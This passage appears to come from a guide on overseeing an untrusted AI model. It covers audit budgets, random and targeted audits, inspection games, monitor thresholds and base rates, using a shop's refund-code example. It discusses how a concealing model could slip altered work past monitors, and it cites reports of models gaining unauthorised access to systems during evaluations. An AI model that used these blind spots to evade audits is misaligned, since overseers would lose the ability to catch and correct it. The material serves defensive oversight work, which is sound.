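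The altered pieces should include honest mistakes, code fitted to visible tests and deliberate departures. Results for each should be reported separately, because an average could hide one kind of change, such as per-item limits, that every monitor misses.

It is harder to test whether very good monitors fail independently. If three monitors each miss one altered piece in a hundred, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same piece one time in a million. By the rule of three, researchers would need about three million altered pieces without a single joint miss to support that figure with 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs. They found that when failures must be extremely rare, no practical experiment can justify assuming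 that they are independent. The shop can measure how often two monitors both miss a fault, but it shouldn't trust the product of three small miss rates.

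## Spending a limited audit budget

Some altered work will get past every monitor, and the shop can find out how much only by examining some of the passed work far more closely. An *audit* here is a thorough examination that costs too much to do for every item. For the refund program, a programmer might spend two days tracing every way money leaves the shop and working out from the rule what should happen in each case.

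Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that independent experts question the staff responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without AI help. They estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit.

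The *audit budget* is the number of such examinations the overseer can carry out in a period. Suppose the shop's untrusted model delivers 1,000 pieces of work a month and the shop can audit 20 of them.

### Choosing what to audit

Suppose 30 of the month's 1,000 pieces are altered. However the shop combines the monitors' verdicts, 50 pieces get a high suspicion score, including ten of the altered ones, and the other 20 altered pieces look sound. If the shop audits 20 pieces chosen at random from all 1,000, an average of 0.6 will be altered. If it chooses the 20 from the suspicious pieces instead, the average rises to four, but it will never audit the altered pieces that look sound.

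Ranking pieces by suspicion alone also leaves out how much an altered piece could lose the shop. A piece with a 40% chance of being altered that could lose the shop £500 has an expected loss of £200. A piece with a 2% chance that could lose it £50,000 has an expected loss of £1,000, so it should be audited first.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, compared ways to spend a limited audit budget, using 824 recorded runs of an airline customer-service agent in 70 scenarios. They weighted each failure by its likely harm, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for an irreversible action. With a budget of 50 runs, spreading them evenly over the scenarios found 25% of the harm-weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found. Favouring scenarios that had already failed often raised this to 67%, and multiplying the failure rate by the harm raised it to 82%. Their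 own method, which also estimated the risk of untried scenarios from features known in advance, such as whether a payment was involved, reached 86%.

The choice mattered less as the budget grew, and with 700 runs even an equal spread found 81%. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, and had no reason to hide its failures. The shop also can't repeatedly run the same scenario to learn about a piece of work, the way Maji and Ghose Chowdhury could.

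An overseer can go further and consider what an audit would achieve. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

suspicion × harm × ease of repair / cost of review

One test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 20% of the total. Ranking answers by suspicion alone and ranking them by the full formula both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. But the formula favoured errors with a definite correction, such as a wrong figure that could be corrected from the source, so it left 72% of the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88% for suspicion alone.

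The improvement had a drawback. In the run that Park and colleagues break down by type of error, the formula excluded from review every answer that distorted the scope of a claim, because it rated those answers as hard to repair. The refund fault is also a mistake about scope, since it concerns what the £500 limit covers. Considering ease of repair makes sense for a newsroom correcting figures against a deadline, but an overseer who suspects concealment should leave it out of the formula, because the shop can reject a program even if it doesn't know how to fix it.

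### Why some audits have to be random

An overseer who audits only suspicious work learns nothing about the rest. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) tested which of two review procedures gave more correct answers on 48 AI-written forecast reports on electricity demand in Singapore. Rechecking the five reports on which the procedures disagreed was enough to prove an exact tie, but rechecking all 48 showed that each procedure had been right on only eight. Likewise, an overseer who audits only the work on which monitors disagree would not find problems that all the monitors miss.

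To estimate the total number of altered pieces, the overseer has to give every piece some known chance of selection. The shop could audit each of the 50 suspicious pieces with a probability of 20% and each of the other 950 with a probability of 1%, which comes to about 20 audits a month. It then counts each altered piece it finds as 1 divided by that piece's chance of selection. Two altered pieces from the suspicious group count as 2 / 0.20 = 10, and one from the rest counts as 1 / 0.01 = 100.

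That last figure is far above the true number, 20. In about 82% of months the shop will find no altered work among the 950 and estimate zero. In most of the others it will find one piece and estimate 100. The estimates average 20, but a single month's estimate is nearly useless, so the shop should pool its results over a year or more.

Tax authorities have long had this problem. The US tax agency, the IRS, examines about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the scores that select other returns for audit. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, replayed random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if the agency could examine only 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000:

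| How the agency picks returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimated average | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| At random, but favouring high predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |

The mixture in the last row found nearly as much money as the purely targeted audits and removed almost all of the bias, but its estimates varied about twice as much from trial to trial as those from a fully random sample. Estimates from purely targeted audits varied less than either, which could mislead an agency that assumes a stable estimate is accurate.

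Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to choose some pieces at random and report those results separately from the audits prompted by warning signs. If the shop finds faults in four of ten suspicious pieces and none of ten random ones, a combined failure rate of 20% would describe neither group.

### How many random audits are enough

If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula as for random tests.

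Bodkin and colleagues use this to suggest a budget of 17 audits per quarter, which has a 99% chance of finding a failure when 25% of the work would fail. The same 17 audits do much worse when failures are rare:

| Share of work that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |
| 1% | 16% | 459 |

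Bodkin and colleagues are mainly concerned with research organisations where many staff no longer understand what their AI systems produce. Seventeen audits suit that problem, but they are a weak check on a model that alters one piece of work in a hundred. For low failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues recommend relying more on warning signs, which help only if the altered work shows some.

If the shop spends ten of its 20 monthly audits on randomly selected work, it will have 120 random results after a year. If 1% of the work is altered, it will have a 70% chance of finding at least one failure in that time. If all 120 pieces pass, the shop can use the rule of three to estimate that no more than about 2.5% of the work is altered, provided the model and its tasks haven't changed much during the year.

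The formula assumes that auditors recognise every altered piece they audit. If they recognise only 70%, the shop has to multiply *f* by 0.7, and the chance of finding at least one altered piece in 17 audits falls from 99% to 96% in the first row and from 16% to 11% in the last. The shop also has to pick each piece at random, separately from the others. If it instead picks one afternoon at random and audits everything from it, it cannot find a fault confined to another day.

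In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked AI agents to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. One model chose predictably from the requests' identification numbers, and the others picked hardly any. Selection therefore needs an outside source of randomness. The shop can have ordinary software draw a random number for each piece after the model has delivered it, so that nobody can know in advance which pieces will get extra scrutiny.

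### Inspections as a deterrent

Audits can find altered work, and they may also keep people honest when those people know they could be inspected. *Inspection games* are mathematical models of this effect.

Suppose the shop hires an outside contractor to test its refund code, and the contractor can secretly skip the tests. The contractor gains *l* if the shop misses this and loses *f* if the shop catches it (*f* here is a penalty, no longer a failure rate). An inspection exposes skipped tests with probability *d*. If the shop inspects with probability *q*, it catches the contractor with probability *dq*, so the contractor's average gain from skipping the tests is

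(1 − dq)l − dqf

The incentive disappears when this is zero or less, which requires

q ≥ l / (d(l + f))

This threshold appears in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013). If skipping the tests saves the contractor £200, getting caught costs £1,800 in lost business, and an inspection catches skipped tests 80% of the time, the shop has to inspect at least 200 / (0.8 × (200 + 1,800)) = 12.5% of jobs. At that rate, the contractor has a 90% chance of gaining £200 and a 10% chance of losing £1,800, so skipping the tests gains nothing on average. If getting caught cost only £40, the formula would give 104%, so even inspecting every job would not be enough.

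If the contractor always does the tests, the shop has no immediate reason to pay for inspections, but if it stops inspecting, the contractor has a reason to skip the tests again. In the version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector collects the penalty and bears the loss from any violation it misses. If an inspection costs £100, the only stable outcome is that the shop inspects 12.5% of jobs and the contractor skips the tests on 100 / (0.8 × 2,000) = 6.25% of all jobs.

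The shop does better if it can commit to an inspection policy in advance. It might announce that it will inspect 13% of jobs and let the contractor verify that those jobs are chosen at random. The contractor then does better by doing the tests on every job, and the shop can't quietly save money by skipping inspections.

### When inspections can run out

In the early 1960s the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied a repeated version of the game, with arms control in mind. The inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the other side can count the inspections. The general solution below comes from *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016).

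Suppose a shop can inspect a contractor's work on only one of two days. The contractor wants to skip the tests once. Skipping gains the contractor one unit if the shop doesn't inspect that day and loses one if it does, since an inspection always catches skipped tests. If the shop inspects on the first day and finds nothing wrong, the contractor knows that the second day is safe. Let *p* be the chance of an inspection on the first day.

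- If the contractor skips the first day's tests, the average gain is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.
- If the contractor waits, the second day is safe only when the shop has already used its inspection, so the average gain is p.

The shop wants to minimize the gain from the contractor's better option, which happens when the two options are equal. So 1 − 2*p* = *p*, and *p* is one third. If the shop gave each day an even chance, the contractor could wait and gain half a unit on average instead of a third.

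With *n* days and *m* inspections left, and a penalty equal to the gain, the chance of inspecting today should be

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

where s(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most *m* days out of *n*. For ten days and three inspections this gives 46 / 176, or 26%, and the shop recalculates it each day. It is a little less than three in ten, because an inspection still in hand protects all the days that remain. The best policy is the same when the contractor might skip the tests several times, even though the shop never learns about the occasions it missed, as long as each penalty is proportional to the gain. Overseers are usually in that position.

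If the shop commits to these probabilities by announcing them and letting a random device make each day's decision, the contractor behaves well while inspections remain and skips the tests as soon as they run out. In the two-day example, the contractor skips the tests one time in three. On average, the contractor gains no less than it would without the commitment, but the shop loses less, because von Stengel assumes that even a caught violation is worse for the shop than good behaviour.

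An overseer should therefore avoid letting anyone see the budget run out. The shop could give each piece of work a 2% chance of an audit, regardless of how many audits it has already done that month. This averages 20 audits a month, but the number will usually fall between 11 and 29, so the shop needs some spare hours.

A long gap between audits can also weaken deterrence. In the model in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm that goes unaudited for long enough concludes that the inspector probably lacks the capacity to audit. From then on, the inspector's willingness to audit deters it less. Publishing the number of completed audits would help, as long as the number remaining stays secret.

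### A model that may have nothing to lose

The prospect of losing business deters the contractor. It is much less clear what would deter an AI model, if anything. If nothing would, *f* is zero and the required inspection rate becomes 1 / *d*. For an inspection that works 80% of the time, that is 125%, so even auditing everything would not remove the incentive.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a system with no concern for people would respond to punishment. In its example, a system that wants to make paperclips needs zinc, which people own. It will buy the zinc instead of stealing it if people can credibly threaten a punishment that would leave it worse off than trading. The argument is sound, but it applies only to a system that wants something people can take away.

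Overseers might try to make a model value its own money or freedom, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that this could backfire. Valuing money may bring the model into conflict with the people it works for, and valuing freedom gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Overseers would be giving up one of their main protections for a rather speculative one.

Penalties can also change a model through training, even if the threat of them does not deter it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) trained a model with an imperfect automatic scorer and added occasional audits, with fines, based on a better one. Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, and each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the model's win rate, as scored by a judge, by about 3.9 percentage points. Classical theory predicts instead that only the average fine should matter, so a fine of 50 in 2% of cases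 should work as well as a fine of 5 in 20%. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) derives the same result for people who try to game a decision rule. The training finding is useful to a developer who trains on audit results, but a shop that rents a finished model does not change the model by auditing its work.

The people around the model do have something to lose. Under Bodkin and colleagues' scheme, a failed audit halts any release that depends on the work until staff fix the problem, which gives managers a strong reason to keep people informed. A fixed charge could be worse than no penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which more parents arrived late after daycare centres began fining them for lateness, because they treated the fine as a price.

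Random audits can detect altered work even if they don't deter the model from altering it. If the shop audits 2% of all work at random and an audit catches an alteration 80% of the time, each altered piece has a 1.6% chance of being caught. If the model alters 100 pieces, the shop has about an 80% chance of catching at least one. It can then limit the damage by withdrawing the model and re-examining its earlier work.

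### A guarantee for selective auditing

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence scores with random checks to control how many errors go unaudited. The overseer sets a target, such as leaving at most 10% of errors unaudited. Each piece of work has a confidence score, and a low score means it looks suspicious. The overseer audits everything that scores below a threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest, say 10%.

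The threshold moves whenever an audit finds an error. If the overseer audited the piece with probability π, the threshold changes by

η(1 − π − α) / π

where α is the target and η sets the size of the steps. With η at 0.05, an error below the threshold lowers it by 0.005, because the overseer is catching errors there and may be able to audit less. An error found in a spot check raises it by 0.4. Such an error stands for about ten above the threshold, nine of which escaped.

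These movements balance when the overseer finds 80 errors below the threshold for each one it finds in a spot check. Nine of about 90 errors then go undetected, which matches the 10% target.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected number of unaudited errors, as a share of the expected total, differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where γ is the spot-check rate and *n* is the expected number of errors. In this example the limit is 30 / *n*. The proof needs no assumptions about the data or the quality of the scores, and it holds even if the AI system changes its behaviour in response to earlier audits. That makes it unusually well suited to an untrusted model.

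The guarantee is weak when altered pieces are rare. It puts the escape rate within one percentage point of the target after 3,000 altered pieces, which would take the shop more than eight years at 30 a month. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that limits unaudited altered pieces as a share of all pieces. The margin then narrows with the total number of pieces, and the shop would reach 3,000 in three months.

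The guarantee fixes the escape rate but doesn't limit the number of audits. It holds even when the scores are poor, but poor scores increase the number of audits needed. If the scores were worthless, the overseer would have to audit about 90% of all work to let only 10% of errors escape. The shop has a fixed budget of 20 audits, so if the threshold requires 200 one month, it has to pay for the extra audits or give up the guarantee.

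Gibbs and colleagues also assume that every audit costs the same and that the auditor is always right. The second assumption matters a great deal here, because a model that conceals its changes would try to make errors the auditor can't recognise. Suppose the model makes 100 errors and the auditor can recognise only 80. The method will hold the escape rate among those 80 to about 10%, or eight errors. The other 20 will pass whether or not anyone audits them, so 28 errors will remain in the work, although the target will appear from the records to have been met.

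Every error also counts equally, so the 10% that escape could include the most expensive ones. The shop can reduce that risk by auditing all code that could release very large sums, whatever its score.

### Before or after the work takes effect

An auditor can hold work back until the audit is finished or examine work that is already in use, and this choice affects what evidence is available. *CatchBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of auditing AI agents, separates audits before, during and after a run because an auditor can use only what the record contains at that point. Before release, the shop's auditor has the refund code and whatever tests people thought of. A month after release, the auditor can also compare real payments with the rule, including payments to customers who returned one item on Monday and another on Thursday.

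A shop that releases a new program before its audit is finished may lose a good deal of money. Suppose the program has a 5% chance of being altered, would lose £400 a day if it were, and otherwise saves the shop £60 a day on average. Releasing it during the audit costs an expected 0.05 × 400 = £20 a day, while holding it back costs £60 a day, so the shop should release it and audit it in use. The length of the audit doesn't affect the choice, because both costs grow in proportion to it. If an altered version could lose £2,000 a day, the expected loss would be £100 a day and the shop should wait.

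That comparison assumes that the harm stops when the audit ends, which may not be true. Nobody can take back customer details that the program has emailed to a stranger. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in AI research can carry over into a trained model, which the developer may then have to retrain. Work with effects like these should wait for its audit even when a problem is unlikely.

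Late results also slow the overseer's learning. Henderson and colleagues replayed tax audits and delayed each year's results by a year, because most real audits take about that long, so the scores always relied on old information. An untrusted model can change much faster than taxpayers do. If the shop replaces its model every few months, year-old audit results are about a model it no longer uses.

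For most shops it makes sense to audit the suspicious and high-stakes pieces before release and the random share afterward. Nearly all the randomly chosen pieces are sound, so holding them would mostly delay good work. To be able to undo a release, the shop should keep the previous version of each program and a record of every payment the new one approves. If a program fails its audit, the shop can then restore the old version and trace the refunds that went out without a second approval.

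## Measuring safety gained against usefulness lost

The shop could avoid every altered refund program by never using the untrusted model, but it would lose everything the model does well. Releasing the model's work unchecked would keep that value but allow all of the harm. To judge a set of checks, the shop has to measure both the harm that still gets through and the value it gives up.

### What to count

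The harm comes from altered work that people use. A high detection rate isn't enough to prevent it, because a flag doesn't help if nobody has time to look at it and the work goes out anyway.

*Usefulness* is how much of the untrusted model's value remains after checks block, delay or alter its work. Suppose each sound piece of work saves the shop £150, and a trusted model's version would save £70. A false alarm then costs £150 if the shop throws the piece away, or £80 if it uses the trusted model's version. If a person reviews the piece for an hour and then releases it, the false alarm costs perhaps £50 plus the delay. Two shops with the same false-alarm rate can therefore lose very different amounts.

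Developers can make a similar mistake when they test how models treat dangerous requests. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports that Anthropic advises measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. A model that refuses every question about self-harm would score well on a test that counts only refusals, but it would not help a person in crisis.

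Suppose the untrusted model delivers 10,000 pieces of work, ten of them altered, and each altered piece that gets used costs the shop £10,000. The work saves about £1.5 million, and the alterations cost £100,000 if none are caught. The trusted model would save only £700,000, so the untrusted model is worth using even without checks. Checks are worth paying for if they cost less than the harm they prevent. If 100 pieces were altered, the losses would reach £1 million, and the shop would do better with the trusted model unless its checks caught a good share of the altered pieces.

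As a crude alternative to checking, the shop could also give a random half of the work to the trusted model. This would halve the expected harm but lose £400,000 in savings. Checks that halve the harm but cost more than that are worse than the random split.

### Moving the alarm threshold

The detection rate of a monitor that gives suspicion scores depends on the threshold the overseer picks, because the monitor flags everything that scores above it.

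A *ROC curve* plots a monitor's detection rate, on the vertical axis, against its false-alarm rate, on the horizontal axis, as the threshold for flagging work changes. When the threshold is above every score, the monitor flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the overseer lowers the threshold, the curve climbs steeply at first, because altered work tends to have the highest scores. It then flattens, because the remaining altered work looks much like sound work. It ends in the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything. A monitor that scored work at random would trace a straight diagonal.

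The table shows one hypothetical monitor at different points on its curve. It assumes that the scores are normally distributed with the same spread for sound and altered work, that every alarm gets a £50 review, and that reviewers are always right.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Altered pieces missed | False alarms | Cost of reviews and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | 4.7 | 10 | £48,000 |
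| 1% | 80% | 2.0 | 100 | £25,000 |
| 5% | 94% | 0.6 | 500 | £32,000 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.1 | 2,000 | £101,000 |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% adds about 33 false alarms for each extra altered piece that the monitor catches. Going from 1% to 5% adds nearly 300 for each extra piece caught, and going from 5% to 20% adds almost 2,800. A miss costs as much as 200 reviews, so the 1% threshold is the best of the four. If a miss cost £100,000, the 5% threshold would be best. If only one piece in 10,000 were altered, the 0.1% threshold would be best. The g-mean² score would be highest at 5% in all these cases, because it doesn't account for the cost of errors or how rare altered pieces are.

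Anthropic has chosen a strict threshold for its biology safeguards, which block dangerous requests from users. In a reply that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that keeping misses very rare causes a significant number of false alarms, even after months of work on the filters. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their more permissive models. Amodei considers the strict threshold worthwhile because a miss could help somebody make a biological weapon.

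Changing the monitor's threshold only trades missed alterations against false alarms. To catch more altered work without more false alarms, the overseer needs a better monitor or better evidence for the monitor to examine.

### Why most alarms are false

At the 1% threshold, the monitor flags 80% of the ten altered pieces, which is eight, and 1% of the 9,990 sound ones, which is about 100. Only eight of its 108 alarms, or 7.4%, are real. This share is the monitor's *precision*. If *b* is the share of work that is altered, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

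precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

When *b* is small, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise precision only from 7.4% to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to 44%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this arithmetic to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The *base rate* is how common something is, and the fallacy is to ignore it. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

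Axelsson then considered a small office whose computers log a million records a day, with two break-ins that each affect ten records. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of those records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. For two-thirds to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. At that rate, detecting 70% of the affected records instead of all of them makes much less difference, lowering the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

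Other statistics can make the shop's monitor look better than it is. Of the 9,892 pieces it passes, 99.98% are sound, but 99.9% of all the work was sound before checking. This monitor is right about 99.0% of the pieces, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%. The monitor's AUROC, the measure Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, is about 0.99, yet most of its alarms are false at every threshold in the table.

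People respond badly to alarms that are usually false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. At the shop, more than nine alarms in ten are false. If bored reviewers recognise only half of the altered pieces they see, they will catch four of the eight that the monitor correctly flags.

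The shop could mix 20 pieces it has altered itself into the 108 alarms. Then 28 of the 128 alarms would be worth catching, and the shop would learn how many of the planted pieces its reviewers recognise. The reviewers would have to do 20 extra reviews, and the shop would have to make sure nobody releases a planted piece.

False alarms can also have causes the shop can fix. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false alarms as closely as real ones. If a single harmless logging routine caused 60 of the shop's 100 false alarms, teaching the monitor to recognise it would leave 48 alarms, of which 17% would be real. The exception should be narrow, so that the monitor still checks other changes in the same file.

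*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It analyses policies of waiting before responding. The shop can wait safely only while the flagged code has no access to real money.

### Adding tests and a budget of 50 reviews

Suppose the shop can review only 50 of the 10,000 pieces. If it picks them at random from the 108 alarms, it will find an average of 8 × 50 / 108 = 3.7 altered pieces.

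It could first run tests on all 108 flagged pieces, which needs four more assumptions:

- The tests fail 75% of the altered pieces that the monitor flagged.
- They also fail 10% of the sound pieces that it flagged.
- Reviewers always recognise altered work.
- The shop releases every piece that doesn't get a review.

Six altered pieces and ten sound ones then fail the tests. Reviewers can examine all 16, of which 38% are altered. The shop has 34 reviews left for the 92 flagged pieces that passed the tests, two of which are altered. On average, these reviews will find another 0.7 altered pieces.

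| What people review | Reviews | Altered pieces found | Altered pieces released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pieces at random from all 10,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| 50 alarms at random | 50 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Only alarms that also failed the tests | 16 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Those 16, then 34 other alarms at random | 50 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Every alarm | 108 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

The tests are therefore most useful for choosing which alarms people review first. If the shop dropped every alarm that passed the tests, it would leave 34 reviews unused.

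The same tests would be a poor first check. Run on all 10,000 pieces, they would fail 999 sound ones and seven or eight altered ones, so fewer than 1% of the failed pieces would be altered. They work here because they run only on the pieces the monitor has selected, of which 7.4% are altered, compared with 0.1% of all pieces.

The 10% assumption is probably the weakest, because unusual but sound code may both look suspicious to the monitor and fail a test written for more ordinary code. If 40% of the flagged sound pieces failed the tests, reviewers would have to examine 46 pieces to find the same six altered ones.

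The shop doesn't have to release the 58 flagged pieces that nobody reviews. It could use the trusted model's versions instead. About 57 of the flagged pieces are sound, so this would cost about £4,500 in lost savings, but it would prevent an average of 1.3 losses of £10,000 each. The two altered pieces that the monitor didn't flag would still get through, and only random audits have much chance of finding them.

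Anthropic used two stages for a much larger search in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security evaluations. An agent-led search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) found three of them. The fourth turned up later in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from runs with internet access.

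Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read only the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

### What checking costs

Organisations rarely publish what monitoring costs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) lists money, computing and staff time among the main barriers, but its discussion of resources gives no amounts. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

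Workshop participants said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. They expected long agent tasks to be particularly expensive to monitor and pointed out that customers may not pay for a feature they didn't ask for. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. Besides the computing expense, reviewers may have to read customers' private information, and one participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study.

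The shop can work out its own bill by adding the cost of each stage:

total = pieces × cost of monitoring + pieces tested × cost of tests + pieces reviewed × cost of review

With invented prices of 5p to monitor a piece, £5 to test one and £50 to review one, the bill is:

| Stage | Pieces | Price per piece | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 10,000 | £0.05 | £500 |
| Tests | 108 | £5 | £540 |
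| Reviews | 50 | £50 | £2,500 |

The reviewers cost more than the computing, although they see only one piece in 200. The tests are worth paying for here, because for £540 they help the shop find three more altered pieces, which would have lost it £30,000.

At these prices, 50 reviews are too few. An alarm that passed the tests still has about a 2.2% chance of being real, so a £50 review prevents an average loss of about £220. Reviewing a piece that the monitor never flagged prevents an average loss of about £2, so such reviews are worthwhile only as random audits.

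Longer reviews would change the decision. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose take about 45 hours each, which would cost £2,250 at the same hourly rate. Replacing a flagged piece with the trusted model's version loses the shop only £80, so it should replace most flagged pieces and save the audits for work it can't replace.

### What the measurements can show

All these calculations need a detection rate, and the shop can't measure one without knowing which pieces are altered. Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices and validated methods for monitoring are still at an early stage. Practitioners told them that it is often unclear what to monitor, trusted standards are missing, and reliable sets of correct answers are hard to get. A paper they quote describes such answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. Rao and colleagues also list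 deceptive behaviour as a barrier, since a model may act differently when it detects monitoring.

Their findings are mostly practitioners' views, and they didn't test any monitors. The workshops took place in spring 2025, before the current models existed. But the unanswered questions remain with better models, and they are harder to answer when a model is better at concealment.

Even when reviewers can tell which pieces of work the model altered, there may be too few to estimate the monitor's detection rate precisely. If reviewers confirm ten altered pieces and the monitor had flagged eight of them, the measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. To get more examples, overseers usually have to alter work themselves, and then the result depends on how well they imitate the model.

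Precision carries over particularly badly from a test to ordinary use because it falls as misbehavior becomes rarer. A better-behaved model causes less harm, but a larger share of the alarms it triggers are false. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports an OpenAI test of how models use a computer, in which misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. A monitor with 80% detection and 1% false alarms would have a precision of 95% on Sol's work and 74% on Astra's. At the shop, where one piece in a thousand is altered, its precision would be 7%.

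#### Known and unknown alterations

Overseers only learn about the alterations that some check catches, so the known ones tend to be easier to catch. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 altered pieces of work are obvious and 300 are subtle. Reviewers find 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 660 known examples. A monitor that catches 95% of the obvious pieces and 10% of the subtle ones will score 91% on the known examples but catch only 69.5% of all altered pieces.

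Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, returning them, and checking what share of the next catch has marks. The shop could estimate the number of altered pieces the same way, multiplying the 660 that reviewers found by the 695 that the monitor found and dividing by the roughly 601 that both found. This gives about 763. The true number is 1,000, and the estimate is too low because the reviewers and the monitor tend to miss the same subtly altered pieces.

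The search of 481 million transcripts raises the same difficulty. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from evaluations by one outside partner that had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, so other kinds of incident could be harder to find.

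Incomplete coverage also limits how much safety monitoring adds. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic acknowledged in an October 2026 securities filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. If a monitor checks 70% of all work and detects 80% of the altered work it checks, the overall detection rate is 56%, assuming altered work is spread evenly. The rate could be much lower if altered work is concentrated in the unchecked 30%.

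#### The average and the worst case

An overall detection rate of 80% can hide a kind of alteration that the monitor mostly misses, so evaluators need a separate rate for each kind. Some low rates will be due to chance, though. If the monitor catches 80% of each of 20 kinds, and evaluators test it on 20 examples of each, there is about a 48% chance that at least one kind will score 60% or lower. Evaluators should retest the lowest-scoring kind on new examples before concluding that the monitor is weak there. The monitor may do even worse on kinds of alteration that nobody thought to test.

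#### Cooperative and concealing models

Detection rates measured on a cooperative model's mistakes may not apply to a model that chooses changes the monitor is likely to pass. In the example, the monitor scores altered work about 3.2 standard deviations above sound work on average. If a concealing model reduced that gap to one standard deviation, the detection rate at the 1% threshold would fall from 80% to 9%.

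The shop would probably not notice, because the monitor would raise about 101 alarms instead of 108, and chance alone moves the number of false alarms up or down by about ten. A month with fewer alarms could mean that the model altered nothing or that it hid its changes well. Experiments in which people or models try to defeat the checks generally show that the same loss of usefulness yields less safety than ordinary tests suggest.

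### When the low risk comes from weak models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to judge the safety of a whole company's AI use. It considers the risk that Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model could cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low".

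Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did have such a misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the models being neither hostile nor very good at concealment. The report acknowledges that hidden abilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

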